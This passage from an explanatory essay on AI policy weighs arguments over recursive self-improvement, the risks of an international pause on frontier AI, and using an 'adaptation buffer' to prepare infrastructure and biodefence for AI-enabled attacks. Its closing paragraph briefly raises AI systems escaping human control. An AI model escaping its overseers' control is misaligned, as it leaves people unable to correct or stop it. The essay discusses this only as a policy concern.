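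The Internet Governance Project also thinks advocates exaggerate recursive self-improvement. It disputes that AI will become autonomous and all-powerful by improving its own software, and notes that predictions of mass unemployment haven't come true. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take self-improvement more seriously but see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

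Those rejections are good evidence that agents can't yet replace researchers altogether, but weaker evidence against faster progress across the field, because much of that progress comes from borrowing, combining and testing existing ideas. Anthropic's models could be improving almost twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, even if agents can't write a publishable paper on their own.

The disagreement still matters for diplomacy, because a government that doubts the danger has little reason to sign. If the chance of catastrophe in Gan's example were 10% with or without a race, the pause would be worth only 0.6 more than a race, and cheating would be more tempting. The response time would have to be at least ln(3)/(0.6/27) ≈ 49 months, far longer than any estimate of the catch-up time.

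### Can a pause make things worse?

Some people who support a slowdown accept that a badly run one could do harm. If governments stop too early, they may study the safety of systems that are soon obsolete, and use up political support and their lead over other countries. Chips would keep accumulating in the meantime, so if the agreement then failed, the race would resume with more computing power than before. People who worked on Plan A estimate about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or weaken significantly within ten years.

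In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic measures for a different reason. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and think that if they are right, policies designed for a sudden superintelligence would make matters worse. For instance, concentrating AI in a few licensed organisations would leave everyone more exposed if one of them failed.

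Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with the accumulating chips. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could easily defend its centres from the other, so if the agreement failed, each would destroy its own before the rival could seize them. This might work, but putting such expensive equipment there would take extraordinary trust, and the host countries would have to agree. Destroying the data centres also wouldn't eliminate the algorithmic methods, which would be public by then.

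A pause could still be worth trying if a race is dangerous enough. The same supporters generally think even a crude pause would be better than none. But its value depends on what governments do with the time and how they plan to end it, so a longer pause isn't always better.

### Using the delay to prepare

Governments could also accept that capabilities will spread and try to make the spread less harmful. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. The paper proposes adaptation as a complement to limits on development, which become less practical as more developers build advanced AI and block useful applications along with harmful ones.

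Toner bases her argument on the falling cost of reaching any given level of AI capability. Restrictions on large computing clusters can affect who reaches the frontier, but a terrorist only needs a model that is good enough, and many people can soon afford one.

She calls the time before that happens an "adaptation buffer", when people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments could prepare for cyberattacks by training the operators of power and water systems, helping put the best models into defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. They could prepare for engineered diseases by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner offers these as illustrations, since she isn't a specialist in either field.

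The buffer gets longer if developers delay the release of dangerous capabilities or if researchers predict those capabilities earlier. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer for one threat had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats.

Kapoor and colleagues also want resilience to become central, and call it the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't rely on stopping those models from spreading.

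Some of the money is starting to arrive. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls "societal resilience". But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that US critical infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. Each AI system they add also needs protection, so adoption can use up some of the buffer.

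### What if the buffer is only months?

In October 2026, the best open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. If a developer found a dangerous ability in its own model three months before release and told defenders immediately, they would have nine or ten months before anyone could download an equally capable model. If it told nobody until the release, they would have six or seven. Early warnings between developers, governments and software companies are therefore among the easiest ways to gain time.

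During that period, software companies can use the stronger model to find and repair flaws before attackers have it. But they also have to get the repairs to users quickly, as GLM-5.3's test attacks on Firefox showed.

A water company can't replace all its old control systems in six months, and nobody can build a vaccine factory that quickly. This work has to begin before anyone knows which model will be dangerous. That favours defences that work against many threats, such as stocks of masks, spare equipment, and staff who have practised running a plant by hand.

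Kapoor and colleagues argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. Slow change gives people some protection from sudden disruption, but it also delays their defences. A criminal group can start using a new model the day it appears, whereas a hospital may first need a budget, a supplier and a safety review.

Toner acknowledges that preparation may not be enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, or someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, there may be almost no buffer. She also isn't confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, since societies have long experience of dangerous people with new tools but none of machines more capable than people. A government that fears losing control of AI would still need some way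 to slow frontier development, even if its hospitals and power stations were well prepared for criminals.
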